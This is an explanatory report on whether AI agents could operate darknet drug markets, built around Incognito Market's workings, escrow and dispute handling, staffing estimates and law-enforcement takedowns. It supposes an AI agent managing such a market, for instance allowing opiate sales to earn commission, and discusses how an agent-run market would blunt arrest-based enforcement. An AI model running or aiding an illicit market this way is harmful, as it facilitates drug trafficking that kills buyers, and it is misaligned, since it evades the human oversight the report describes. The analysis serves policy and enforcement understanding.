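# Could autonomous AI agents operate illicit online marketplaces, and what would stop them?

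## What is a darknet market, and what would it mean for an AI to run one?

A darknet market is a website, reachable only through an anonymity network such as Tor, where many sellers offer mostly illegal goods for cryptocurrency. It resembles eBay or Amazon, with listings, a search box and seller ratings. Drugs are the main product, followed by digital goods such as stolen passwords. Buyers and sellers use false names and cannot take each other to court, so someone has to hold the money, settle disputes and remove cheats. The operator, also called the administrator, does this and controls the market's software, money and rules. Whether AI could replace the operator depends on what the job involves, and following a single purchase shows most of it.

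### One order, from listing to delivery

Incognito Market sold drugs from October 2020 to March 2024. Its operator, Rui-Siang Lin, pleaded guilty in a New York court. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes how the site worked in *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026).

A buyer first opened the Tor browser. Tor encrypts a connection and passes it through a chain of relays, which makes it very hard to tell who is visiting a site or where the site's server is. The buyer then logged in and deposited cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to each other without a bank, in an account at the site's own "Incognito Bank". This gave the operator control of the money. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021), a study of two earlier markets, points out that users control such accounts only in name, since operators can revoke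 access at will.

Each listing belonged to a vendor, who sold and shipped the goods. Incognito's vendors had to register and pay an admission fee. On a typical market, the buyer compares vendors by their ratings and past sales, places an order and gives a postal address, usually encrypted so that only the vendor can read it. The payment often goes into escrow, meaning that the operator holds it until the goods arrive or someone settles a dispute. The vendor sends the parcel by ordinary mail and gets the money when the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer doesn't respond, the software releases the payment after a few weeks. Some vendors refuse escrow and demand payment up front.

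Lin kept 5% of every sale and used the money to pay for servers and staff. Incognito handled more than $105 million in drug sales over more than 640,000 transactions, an average of roughly $164 an order, of which about $8 went to the market.

A market's moderators settle disputes and enforce its rules, though on many sites the administrators do this work themselves. For example, DarkBay prohibited listings for weapons, contract killing and human trafficking, and Monopoly's moderators banned fake COVID-19 vaccines (Bracci, Nadini et al., 2020, *Dark Web Marketplaces and COVID-19*).

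After the order, the buyer publicly rates the vendor. Because no court will enforce a deal, a good rating is worth money. When the Evolution market vanished in 2015, its vendors had to start again without ratings on a rival market, Agora. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that these vendors' prices fell by up to 9% on average and took about three months to recover.

The buyer never pays the vendor directly in this sequence. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) traces 40 million Bitcoin transactions involving 31 markets and describes each market's payments as a star, with the market at the center and its users at the points. Whoever controls the market can keep the money it holds. Lin did this in March 2024, when he closed Incognito with at least $1 million of its users' deposits and then threatened to publish their records unless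 they paid him. Closing a market to keep the deposits is called an exit scam.

### From Silk Road to 2026

People sold drugs online well before 2011, but mostly through channels and payment services that police could trace. Silk Road, which opened that year, combined Tor with Bitcoin, and nearly every later market has copied the design. The FBI closed it in 2013. Agora and Evolution together then handled more than 90% of the trade, until Evolution's administrators disappeared with about $34 million in March 2015 and Agora's administrators voluntarily closed their market that August. AlphaBay dominated next, until an international police operation shut it down in 2017. Hydra was then the leading market until American and German authorities closed it in April 2022. European police shut down Archetyp, one of the longest-running drug markets, in June 2025.

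The trade has outlasted all of them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), in *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, cites an estimate of $2.5 billion in darknet market sales in 2025, most of it related to drugs. CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) reports a similar figure, based on an analysis of blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. An earlier analysis by the blockchain firm Chainalysis, *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*, put revenue at $3.1 billion in 2021 and $1.5 billion in 2022, the year Hydra closed. If these estimates are comparable, the markets have regained most of the revenue they lost. The growth is less in doubt than the totals. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, also found growth in 2025, of 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in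 2025*. All these totals are probably too low, because analysts can count only the payments they can link to a market, and some markets take Monero, a currency designed to hide its transactions.

### Markets, shops and guarantee groups

Incognito and Silk Road were multi-vendor markets, where the operator provides a venue and other people sell. Two other kinds of illicit marketplace matter here because their operators have to do different work.

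An autoshop sells digital goods, such as stolen card data, automatically and usually for a single seller. The software delivers the data once the buyer pays, so nothing has to be posted and there are no outside vendors to supervise. The nearest category that analysts measure is the "fraud shop". The volume of these shops fell from about $205 million to $87.5 million in a year, according to Chainalysis figures republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, as authorities took down their infrastructure and some of the business moved to Chinese-language networks on the messaging app Telegram. Drug dealers and counterfeiters have also been moving to their own single-vendor shops as police close the large markets, according to ThaiCERT's *“Operation RapTor” Leads to Arrest of Over 270 Dark Web Traffickers*. These sellers still have to post parcels, so their shops are less automated than autoshops.

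Counts of "darknet markets" often mix these types. The 30 sites that Bracci and colleagues studied range from large multi-vendor markets to specialized shops with as few as eight listings. Chainalysis ranked Brian Dumps, a card-data shop, among the five highest-earning darknet markets of 2022.

"Guarantee" groups operate in channels on messaging apps instead of on a website. Vendors there advertise goods and services such as money laundering, stolen personal data and deepfake software, mostly to people who run online scams. The group's administrators act as the escrow, hence the name. The largest recent example is Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language platform on Telegram. The U.S. Department of the Treasury calls it "a large illicit online marketplace" in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). Reddick (2026) reports in *US disrupts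 Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that it had more than 4,600 vendors and had processed at least $24 billion since 2022. TRM Labs puts the amount processed above $36 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Even the lower number is nearly ten times a year's sales on all darknet markets. The comparison somewhat overstates Xinbi's relative size, because its total covers about four years and includes laundered money as well as sales. Still, counting only drug sites on Tor as illicit marketplaces leaves out what may be the larger part of the business.

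The operator of a guarantee group has little software to build, because Telegram supplies the channels and Tether, the company behind the dollar-linked token USDT, supplies the currency. But both companies can withdraw what they supply. Telegram removed Xinbi's predecessor, Huione Guarantee, after about $31 billion in activity. In September 2026 a US court authorized the seizure of Xinbi's channels, and the government seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets connected to the platform, some of it with Tether's cooperation. Xinbi's administrators said they would switch to a token that is harder to seize.

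### Four degrees of automation

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. The tools might be a web browser, a program that runs code, an email account or a cryptocurrency wallet. The model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action.

This differs from the automation that markets already have. An escrow timer follows a rule that a programmer wrote in advance, and it releases the payment whether or not the vendor was honest. An agent could read the buyer's complaint and the vendor's reply, look up both parties' histories and decide who should get the money, though it might decide badly. Operators currently make these judgments themselves or pay moderators to make them.

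"An AI running a market" can therefore mean several things, and they differ mainly in what is left for people to do.

| Degree | Who does the daily work | Who controls the money and rules | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People, with help from AI | A human operator | The human operator |
| Agents as staff | Agents | A human operator | The human operator |
| Agent as manager | Agents | An agent, day to day | A human owner |
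| No owner | Agents | No person | No person |

Lin's case helps illustrate the difference between AI as a tool, as staff and as a manager. Prosecutors say he had "ultimate decision-making authority over every aspect" of Incognito, and in January 2022 he announced that vendors could sell opiates there. If he had asked a chatbot to help write the site's code or draft that announcement, AI would have been a tool. If agents had been his staff, they would have answered complaints, screened vendors and repaired the site, while Lin still made the decision about opiates. If an agent had been the manager, it would have made that decision too, perhaps allowing opiates to earn more commission, and Lin would have done little except collect the proceeds.

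The boundary between those last two arrangements is blurry. An owner who can switch the agent off or empty its wallet still has control, however rarely he uses it. He is still worth arresting, though investigators would have fewer messages and decisions to connect to him. If a market has no owner, nobody can shut it down on request. A market could be designed to have no owner, or it could lose its owner through death or loss of access.

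The degree of AI control can also vary by task within one site. An agent might settle every dispute while only the human operator can move the money. In mixed cases, control of the money is the better guide to who runs the market, because whoever controls the deposits can end the market at any time, as Lin did.

### Running a market is not selling on one

A vendor has to obtain drugs, store them, pack them and mail them, which a language model cannot do without people or machines to act for it. An AI operator would not face this obstacle, because operators never handle the drugs. More than 1,800 vendors supplied the narcotics sold on Incognito, which totaled more than a ton, while Lin ran the site from St. Lucia and other places. His work consisted of software, messages, payments and decisions, all of which he handled through a computer.

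Operators get no legal leniency for this distance. Lin's convictions include conspiracy to distribute narcotics, and the judge called his the "most serious drug crime" she had faced in 27.5 years. But for an AI agent, the distance removes the most obvious physical obstacle. The remaining question is whether agents can do the computer work well enough, for long enough, while criminals try to cheat them and police try to find the server.

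### Why it matters who is in charge

Police rely heavily on finding and arresting people to fight darknet markets. European authorities sent about 300 officers after the administrator, moderators, leading vendors and technical infrastructure of one market, Archetyp, according to HSToday's *Europe-Wide Takedown Hits Longest-Standing Dark Web Drug Market, Europol Says*. They arrested eight people, including the creator and administrator in Spain, as Eurojust reported in *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025). The site had some 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users.

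Arrests and prison sentences would be less effective against a market run by an AI agent. There might be no person whose arrest would shut down the site. The US Attorney said that Lin's 30-year sentence "puts traffickers on notice", which may make a person hesitate to deploy an agent but would not deter an agent that is already running.

Vendors and buyers, however, would be as exposed as they are now, and they already account for most of the arrests. In November 2026 the FBI announced that Operation TorNado, an effort spanning 14 countries, had led to 354 arrests and the seizure of more than $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*). Those arrested were vendors and buyers, and the main targets had traded on five markets that were already offline (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*).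 Police had closed the markets first and then worked out who had used them, a method that doesn't depend on the operator being human.

Some evidence suggests that pressure on vendors does lasting damage even when overall trade recovers. After police closed AlphaBay and another large market, Hansa, in 2017, the number of buyers soon returned to its earlier level. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues found that the number of vendors active on several markets at once fell by 97% and stayed low until the data end in early 2021. Their data cover only Bitcoin, so some of those vendors may have changed currency. If the effect is real, a market without a human operator would still be vulnerable through the people who mail the parcels.

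## What work does running a market take, and how is that known?

Whether an AI agent could do Rui-Siang Lin's job depends on what the job involved, which is harder to find out than what his vendors sold. Market operators publish listings and reviews because buyers need them, but they keep complaints, staff messages and accounts private. Outsiders therefore learn about the work of running a market mostly from seized servers and criminal cases, which cover only a few sites.

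### What the public pages show

Most research on these markets uses scrapes, which are copies of a site's public pages that a program collects by following links. More than 60 papers have used data from darknet markets or their forums since 2013, according to *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022).

Many researchers draw on Gwern's *Darknet Market Archives (2013–2015)*. In December 2013, after the FBI closed Silk Road, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, began copying the English-language markets weekly and sometimes daily. With copies that other people contributed, the archive covers about 89 markets and more than 37 forums, in over 43 million files. The *‘DNM Archives’ directory* lists about 100 works that use it, the latest from 2026. Judging by their titles, most are about vendors, prices, reputations or the language of listings, and few are about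 the people who ran the sites.

A program cannot copy a whole market at one instant. Pages fail to load over Tor, listings disappear while it runs, and staff sometimes ban the account it is using. A page that appears in a scrape probably existed, but a page's absence is only weak evidence that it didn't. Gwern cites a 2015 study that concluded that drugs made up only 1–2% of sales on Silk Road 2, the first Silk Road's successor. Gwern suspects that the study's program got stuck in the e-book section shortly before the site went offline. The researchers kept no error log, so nobody can check whether this happened.

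Scraped copies of a market also tend to miss evidence of staff work. When moderators ban a dishonest vendor, the vendor's profile, listings and bad reviews all vanish, so a copy made the next day shows better average ratings and no sign that anyone intervened.

The market Evolution ran from January 2014 to March 2015. Boekhout, Blokland and Takes (2023), in *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014–2015)*, built a database from 96 copies of its forum and 115 copies of its market pages in Gwern's archive. The database holds more than 500,000 posts and 80,000 listings. Five tables describe the forum, including its topics, posts and users, and five describe the market, including its listings, vendors and feedback. An eleventh links about 60% of vendors to forum users with the same name.

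It still has large gaps. Nearly two-thirds of the listing records lack a product description because the program missed the page that contained it. There are also 3,810 forum topics with no posts, mostly because copying failed in September and October 2014. The feedback shows only the first and last letters of each buyer's name, so researchers cannot follow a buyer from one purchase to the next.

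Some traces of staff work survive. Forum members had titles such as administrator, market moderator, forum moderator and public relations, so Evolution's staff evidently divided up the work. The forum's sections are numbered up to 40, but the copies contain only 30 of them. Boekhout and colleagues infer that at least ten sections were hidden from ordinary users, as areas for moderators and administrators usually are. On 38 occasions more than one account had the same username, probably because people signed up again after the staff banned them. In May 2014 the administrators replaced ten vendor ranks, based only on the number of sales, with five levels that also required a minimum revenue and 90% positive feedback. The public pages record this decision but not who wanted it, what problem it addressed or how much work it took.

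### How much the scrapes miss

Researchers can rarely compare a scrape with a market's true records. Hansa is an exception, because Dutch police seized its database in July 2017 after secretly running the site for a month. Cuevas and colleagues had made 14 successful scrapes of Hansa between 2015 and 2017, and they checked these against the database on police premises. They never held the police data, according to the study's *Artifact Appendix*. Other researchers can download the scrapes but cannot repeat the comparison.

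An average scrape caught 57% of the listings that had existed up to that date, 63% of the reviews and 75% of the active vendors. Even combined, the 14 scrapes missed about 46% of everything they were meant to capture. The missing listings had an average price of $626, against $390 for those in the scrapes, and were four times as likely to have been deleted. Scrapes therefore overrepresent cheap, popular goods that stay on sale for a long time.

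Estimates of revenue were further off. Researchers usually cannot see sales, so they count reviews instead and multiply by the listed price. For Hansa this method gave total sales of $13.1 million. The database showed $50.1 million. For March 2017, a month with complete order records, Cuevas and colleagues separated the causes of the error:

| What the estimate counts | Hansa's sales, March 2017 |
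|---|---|
| Reviews in the scrapes | $1.18 million |
| All reviews in the database | $2.55 million |
| All orders, assuming one item each | $3.36 million |
| All orders, with true quantities | $3.71 million |
| All orders, with quantities and shipping | $3.85 million |

About half of the shortfall comes from pages that the program never copied. Most of the rest comes from buyers who left no review.

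Many studies have had far fewer than 14 scrapes. In simulations of markets like Hansa, a single scrape captured about 14% of what a market contained over its lifetime, and two captured about 31%, even when the program loaded a page every second, which few markets would allow.

Not every published estimate should be multiplied by four. Gwern describes earlier checks of scrapes against sales records from the Silk Road trial, the criminal complaint over Silk Road 2 and one Agora vendor's leaked account, all of which found the scrapes reasonably accurate. The difference may be that Silk Road reportedly pressed its buyers to leave reviews, while many Hansa buyers left none. Some operators also deleted old reviews, after 150 days on Dream Market and after 240 on Hydra, so the error depends on when the researcher scrapes the site.

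Seized databases are incomplete too. Hansa's order numbers ran up to 589,038, but only 312,128 order records survived, even including backups, because the site had deleted the other 47%. Van de Laarschot and Van Wegberg, who had used the same database earlier, filled the gap by treating reviews as orders. Cuevas and colleagues instead used the record of money transfers, which was about 98% complete.

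Even a perfect database would leave out much of what operators do. It might record that someone refunded an order, but not what the buyer and vendor said, who decided, or how long the decision took. Criminal cases can supply some of this, because investigators read messages, interview staff and use the site themselves. But prosecutors build these cases to prove one person's guilt, so they have a reason to stress how much that person controlled.

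### A list of the tasks

The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Rui-Siang Lin*, is the most detailed public account of how Incognito ran day to day. Mark Rubins, an FBI task force officer, swore to it in early 2024. He had bought drugs on the site under false identities and reviewed the contents of its servers. Prosecutors gave more details at sentencing, which The Record reported in *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market* (2026).

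The table combines these accounts with the evidence from Evolution and Hansa. The sources rarely state how often a task came up, so the daily rates are averages calculated from totals, and the entries without numbers are judgments.

| Task | How often it recurs | What judgment it needs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Large effort at the start, then repairs and changes | What to build, and how to change it without losing money or records | U.S. Attorney's Office; Boekhout and colleagues |
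| Hosting | Continuous, with regular bills | Which suppliers to rely on, and what to do when a server fails | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Vendor admission | One or two acceptances a day on Incognito, plus an unknown number of refusals | Whether an applicant's history is genuine | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Listing rules | Rules change rarely; Hansa gained about 145 listings a day | What to allow, and whether a listing disguises something else | U.S. Attorney's Office; Cuevas and colleagues |
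| Escrow | Every order that uses it | Very little, unless someone objects | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Disputes | Probably between five and a hundred a day on Incognito | Whom to believe | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Support | Daily; Evolution's forum received about 1,200 posts a day | What a user needs, and whether the request is a trick | Boekhout and colleagues |
| Promotion | Occasional | What will attract customers | The Record |
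| Security | Continuous | Whether unusual traffic is an attack | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Staff management | Occasional | Whom to trust, and with how much | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Cash-out | Irregular | When to take money out, and which services to trust with it | U.S. Department of Justice; The Record |

Several of these tasks mix routine steps, which ordinary software can handle, with decisions that it can't. Vendor admission is typical. Applicants to Incognito described their experience on darknet markets, named the other markets where they sold and paid a non-refundable $750. A program can collect the form and the fee, but someone has to decide whether the applicant really is the well-reviewed vendor from another site or is only using that vendor's name.

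Incognito's administrators could expel a vendor for scams, a lot of negative feedback, ignoring the administrators' questions, or posting fake reviews to increase sales. Software can count bad reviews, but to recognize fake ones, a moderator has to notice that several buyers write alike or that their purchases make no sense.

Other tasks needed hardly any human attention. Incognito's software handled payments and commission. It also ranked vendors by reviews and sales and displayed the top ten, which promoted them. Under a "community governance" program, users who had bought or sold enough could vote on the site's regulations, though Lin kept the final say on policy.

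### Incognito Market from the inside

Lin was a founding member of the market in October 2020 and led it from about January 2022, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Other events that month fit a change of leadership. On January 9 and 10, a customer leased two of the site's main servers from a foreign company that advertised hosting for darknet markets. Lin's announcement about opiates came on January 22.

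Lin was then about 20. For at least part of the next two years he also worked in St. Lucia as an assistant technician for the government of Taiwan. He gave the island's police a four-day course on cybercrime and cryptocurrency. Prosecutors credit much of Incognito's growth to his programming. They told the court that he had made the site easy to use, created its "bank" and given vendors bots to help them find customers.

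The complaint describes three servers. One filtered out floods of junk traffic, which rival markets often use to try to knock each other offline. Another held the records of users, vendors and orders, and the third handled the bank. Investigators counted more than 14 million connections between the filter and the records server in about 100 days, or some 140,000 a day. No human could have reviewed that traffic, so this part of security was already automatic. People still had to set up the filter and notice when it failed.

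The FBI first searched Incognito's servers in July 2022. The market went offline briefly during the search, then ran for another 20 months.

Accounts differ on how much of the daily work Lin did. According to the complaint, he set policy, decided which vendors could sell and directed "at least one other employee", and the size of the staff had varied since the launch. He also appeared to have the final say in disputes. WIRED has reported that one of the site's moderators was an FBI informant, who told the bureau of overseeing "95 percent" of the site's transactions. That claim suggests the moderator ran the market, while prosecutors say Lin controlled it.

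Both descriptions could be accurate. A moderator can handle nearly all the cases that need attention while someone else owns the code, holds the money and writes the rules. Each side also had a reason to emphasize its part. An informant benefits from seeming important to the FBI, and the most serious charge in the complaint required prosecutors to show that Lin had organized or supervised at least five other people. The dispute suggests that an operator can hand over most daily decisions and still keep control, which would also be true if the moderator were an AI agent.

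Some of those decisions were hard, especially when they involved fentanyl, an opioid so strong that a small amount in a counterfeit pill can kill. Incognito's software flagged listings that might involve fentanyl but left a person to decide what to do about them. Fentanyl reached buyers anyway. Rubins describes seven undercover purchases. Laboratories had finished testing five when he swore the complaint, and three of those contained fentanyl. None of the three listings had "fentanyl" in its title. Two advertised pressed "M30" pills, which carry an imprint associated with oxycodone, and the third advertised a "China white" heroin mix.

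A filter that searched titles only for "fentanyl" would have passed all three. A person who knew the trade might have stopped at least one, whose title advertised something 60 times stronger than heroin. But a moderator working from text, whether a person or an agent, can only guess what is in a pill. In September 2022 a 27-year-old man from Arkansas died after taking supposed oxycodone he had bought on the site.

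The published clues that led investigators to Lin came from ordinary mistakes on the business side of his work. He had bought a domain from a legitimate company with a cryptocurrency wallet registered in his own name. His account at the company led to his phone number, an address in Taipei and an email address that contained his first name. In October 2023 he applied for a US visa with the same phone number and email address, and enclosed his photograph. Officers arrested him in May 2024 at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, on his way to Singapore.

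By then he had already carried out his exit scam, taking at least $1 million. That equals roughly eight months of Incognito's average commission, so closing the site paid far better in the short run than keeping it open. He pleaded guilty in December 2024. Along with the 30-year sentence, the judge ordered him to forfeit about $105 million, the value of everything sold on the site and many times what he earned from it.

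### How many orders and disputes?

Incognito handled about 640,000 orders in some 1,245 days, or about 514 a day. Most needed no attention from staff, and most of the work came from orders that went wrong.

Neither the complaint nor the Hansa study gives the share of orders that ended in a dispute. Cuevas and colleagues removed about 119,000 of Hansa's 312,000 surviving order records before their analysis. These don't show the dispute rate, because they included unpaid orders and orders declined by vendors as well as refunds. The next table therefore uses three possible rates, assuming that a moderator needs 30 minutes to read the messages, ask questions and decide.

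| Share of orders disputed | Disputes in total | Disputes per day | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 2% | 12,800 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 32,000 | 26 | 12.9 |

At the lowest rate, one person could settle all the disputes in a morning, and at the highest, two people could do it in about six and a half hours each. A market with more than 400,000 buyer accounts could therefore need only one or two people to handle disputes.

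The average understates how busy the market became, however. When investigators copied the main database in August 2023, it contained 224,791 orders. If those were all the orders placed up to then, the remaining 415,000 came in the last seven months, at nearly 2,000 a day. A 5% dispute rate would then mean almost 100 disputes a day, enough work for six full-time moderators.

The August database may also have been incomplete, as Hansa's was. The number of accounts gives this some support, because in August 2023 Incognito had 255,519 customer accounts, well over half of its final total, but only about a third of its final orders. The site may have deleted old records, or customers may have begun to buy more often. The true peak was probably between 514 and 2,000 orders a day.

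At the average rate, the 95% of transactions in the informant's claim would be about 490 a day, and spending one minute on each would take more than eight hours. The informant presumably meant being responsible for whatever went wrong in those transactions rather than looking at each one.

Disputes are only part of the work. Admitting one or two vendors a day would take perhaps an hour. Checking new listings could take longer than everything else. If Incognito had gained listings as fast as Hansa did, about 145 a day, spending two minutes on each would add almost five hours of work a day. Support is the hardest task to estimate because Incognito's messages are not public. A reasonable guess is that the whole site would need two to five full-time workers in an average month, and perhaps ten at the peak, if they did everything carefully. The complaint suggests that Incognito managed with fewer,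 so its staff may have skipped some checking.

### Was labor ever what limited these markets?

Cheap AI labor could produce more and bigger markets if wages were a large cost or if operators couldn't find enough staff. At Incognito, wages seem to have been a small cost. A 5% commission on $105 million is $5.25 million. Admission fees from 1,800 vendors would have added $1.35 million, and the final theft at least $1 million, for a total of about $7.6 million. Prosecutors say Lin made more than $6 million in profit, which leaves at most about $1.6 million, or about a fifth of the income, for staff, servers and everything else over 41 months.

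This calculation is rough because cryptocurrency prices moved a great deal in those years and the market may have had other income, such as from featured listings. If it is approximately right, an operator who replaced every moderator with AI agents that cost nothing would have increased his profit by about a quarter at most, which is worthwhile but would not change the nature of the business.

Labor shortages can still ruin a market, as they did at Silk Road 2. Police arrested several of its staff soon after it opened. According to Gwern, the remaining staff were inactive or overwhelmed, the site had no working escrow, and scammers took over. Its operators could presumably afford more moderators, but they had difficulty finding people they could trust who were willing to take the risk.

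Evolution had enough staff to assign moderation and public relations to different people, and it became one of the two largest markets of its time. Incognito also grew large with just Lin and a few helpers, so staff numbers don't seem to explain which markets succeeded. Evolution's larger staff also did not stop its administrators from eventually stealing the deposits, as Lin did.

Skill may have been scarcer than labor. Few people can write a market's software, protect it from attacks and handle cryptocurrency safely, and fewer still will risk decades in prison to do it. Prosecutors described Lin's programming as central to Incognito's success. If agents could supply that skill, they might mainly let more people start markets, since existing operators have managed without much help. New markets would still need to attract vendors and buyers who trusted them with their money, which takes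 more than programming.

Agents could also make an operator less vulnerable to informants on his staff. Every moderator sees part of the business and may be working for the police, or may start to after an arrest. Besides the informant at Incognito, Gwern mentions a mole at the first Silk Road and infiltration at its successor. Replacing moderators with agents would save an operator little money, but the police would lose one of their best ways to infiltrate the market.

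## Could an agent hold buyers' money and settle disputes?

An agent could replace Incognito's moderators only if it could decide who should get the money when an order goes wrong. Holding the money in the meantime takes little skill, and ordinary software already does it. But whoever holds the money can steal it, so users need a reason to trust the operator not to, whether the operator is a person or an AI.

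### Four ways to pay for an order

Many markets use central escrow by default, holding the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer never does, automatic release pays the vendor after a deadline. On Agora, a buyer could stop this by contesting the sale, and the site then offered to mediate, according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017). The deadline protects vendors from forgetful buyers, but a buyer whose parcel is late has to complain before time runs out.

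With early release, which users call "finalizing early", the vendor receives the money before the goods arrive. Markets often reserve this for vendors they trust. Wall Street Market had a version called "First", which paid the vendor directly. *We must work together for the good of all* (Cheung, 2019), a study of Wall Street Market and Tochka, found that Wall Street Market offered "First" only to "trusted" vendors and warned buyers that it was the least safe way to pay. Other vendors persuaded buyers to release payment early. One buyer did so because the vendor wouldn't send a tracking number otherwise, and was still waiting two weeks later.

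These arrangements differ mainly in who bears the risk. A buyer who pays in advance bears nearly all of it. Escrow shifts much of it to the vendor, who may lose the money if the post office loses the parcel, the buyer lies, the cryptocurrency falls in value, the operator steals the deposits or the police seize them. The FBI seized deposits at Silk Road. It took 114,336 bitcoins, 89% of which came from 15 addresses at the end of a chain of escrow payments, according to Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Discovery in Cryptocurrency Transactions*. The market itself risks almost nothing. It only holds other people's money and, unlike a traditional guarantor, does not have to pay if the seller cheats, as Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*.

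Andrei and colleagues examined about 467,000 drug sales on AlphaBay between 2015 and 2017. About 80% of the listings used escrow, and vendors with many repeat customers used it less. Among listings that the same vendor posted at about the same time, those with escrow sold about five fewer items each, against an average of 15 for all listings. Escrow increased sales only for orders above roughly $1,100. The researchers suggest that good reviews are enough to reassure buyers placing small orders, but that a vendor might sacrifice a good reputation to steal a large payment. Vendors chose which listings had escrow, so some of the difference may come from the goods themselves. If the explanation is right, a market whose escrow people distrusted would lose its large orders first.

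With multi-signature payment, the buyer, the vendor and the market's operator each hold a digital key, and a payment needs approval from two of the three. If the parcel arrives, the buyer and vendor approve the payment. If they disagree, the operator adds its approval to that of whichever party it believes. The operator can't move the money alone, so one who disappears gains nothing from these orders.

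An operator can still abuse this arrangement. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) describes a similar design, in which a mediator gives the winner of a dispute the missing part of a key, and notes that the mediator may rule unfairly. An operator who secretly ran a vendor's account would hold two of the three keys and could take any payment made to that account. Buyers also have to look after a key, which is more trouble than making a deposit. Incognito's "bank" was simpler for users but more dangerous, because the operator controlled all the deposits.

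None of these payment methods needs AI when orders go well, and ordinary code can settle some disputes. For example, eBay has used a rule that the buyer wins if tracking shows the item hasn't arrived and the seller doesn't respond. Settling a dispute takes judgment when both sides respond and their stories conflict.

### A parcel that never arrived

Suppose a buyer pays $164, the average price of an order on Incognito, and two weeks later complains that nothing has arrived. The complaint stops the timer, so the money stays in escrow. The vendor replies that the parcel went out the day after the order. A moderator, or an agent doing the moderator's job, has to work out what happened. The vendor may have sent nothing, the post office may have lost the parcel, customs may have seized it, a neighbor may have taken it, or the buyer may have received it and want a refund anyway.

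The obvious evidence in a dispute over a missing parcel is the tracking number. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020), a study of eBay disputes, describes a buyer who complained that a parcel was missing and a seller who asked for one more week. The tracking record showed no movement, so eBay's software automatically refunded the buyer.

A darknet moderator usually has less evidence. Usually only the vendor can read the buyer's address, so the moderator can't easily check that a tracking number belongs to the order. The tracking page may also be fake. Cheung found buyers whose vendors had sent them to the websites of nonexistent courier companies. One of these vendors used the fake site to demand several extra payments to get the parcel "through customs". Even a genuine tracking record shows only that some parcel reached an address.

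The next step is to look at both parties' histories. In another of the eBay cases, a buyer paid $142.99 for a phone and complained that the box was empty. The buyer sent photographs, but these proved little because anyone can photograph an empty box. The seller had been on the site for more than 12 years and through over 2,000 disputes. The arbitrator ruled against the buyer, who had eight open empty-box cases involving similar items.

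A buyer's order history can help a moderator judge claims that parcels never arrived. If 2% of honest buyers' parcels go missing, an honest buyer who places ten orders has less than a one in 1,000 chance of losing three or more, so three claims in ten orders are strong grounds for suspicion. This assumes that losses are independent, which they would not be for a buyer on a bad postal route. Ordinary code can do this calculation, but it doesn't help a moderator judge a claim about a buyer's first order. Darknet markets have many new accounts, and Cheung notes that banned people can easily open another.

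The moderator then rules. A vendor on one of the markets in Cheung's study described losing such a case. According to the vendor, the buyer filed a complaint shortly before the parcel arrived, which froze the payment, and then denied receiving the parcel. The staff, who had no way to know whether the vendor was telling the truth, cancelled the order.

After a ruling, code can take over again and refund the buyer or pay the vendor. The market can enforce its decision at once because it holds the money. It cannot do so for deals made outside the site, and a Wall Street Market manager told buyers cheated in such deals that the staff would not "become darknet cops".

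These disputes are hard to settle mainly because only the buyer and vendor can observe the parcel. The buyer knows what arrived, and the vendor knows what was sent, or at least how the supply was labelled, since vendors are often unsure how pure their drugs are. A moderator receives only text and pictures. A photograph of white powder could show any powder, and a laboratory report could describe a sample from somewhere else. A lawful marketplace can ask the buyer to return the goods and have someone inspect them, but a darknet market has nowhere to receive them. A more intelligent moderator would not solve this problem, because the evidence submitted can't establish what was in the parcel.

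A ruling is therefore partly a decision about whom to expose to fraud. Dishonest buyers will claim that their parcels never came if the market always refunds missing ones, and dishonest vendors will stop shipping orders if it never does. Moderators can keep both kinds of fraud at a tolerable level even though they will get some cases wrong.

### How often do orders go wrong?

No published study gives the share of darknet orders that end in a dispute, but AlphaBay's ratings are a rough substitute. In the data that Andrei and colleagues used, the average vendor had about 46 positive reviews and 0.5 negative ones, so about 1% of reviews were negative. This matches the lowest of the three dispute rates used earlier to estimate Incognito's workload, at which Incognito would have had about five disputes a day. The true dispute rate could well be higher, because a buyer who gets a refund may not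 leave a bad review, and a vendor may bargain with an unhappy customer before the review appears.

Most research on disputes looks at how people respond to them rather than how often they occur. *Conflict Management in Illicit Drug Cryptomarkets* (Morselli, Décary-Hétu and colleagues, 2017) classified discussions between buyers and vendors on market forums and found six responses: putting up with the loss, avoiding the other party, publicly denouncing them, asking a third party to intervene, negotiating, and making threats. It found no violence, which would be hard to carry out against someone whose name and address are unknown.

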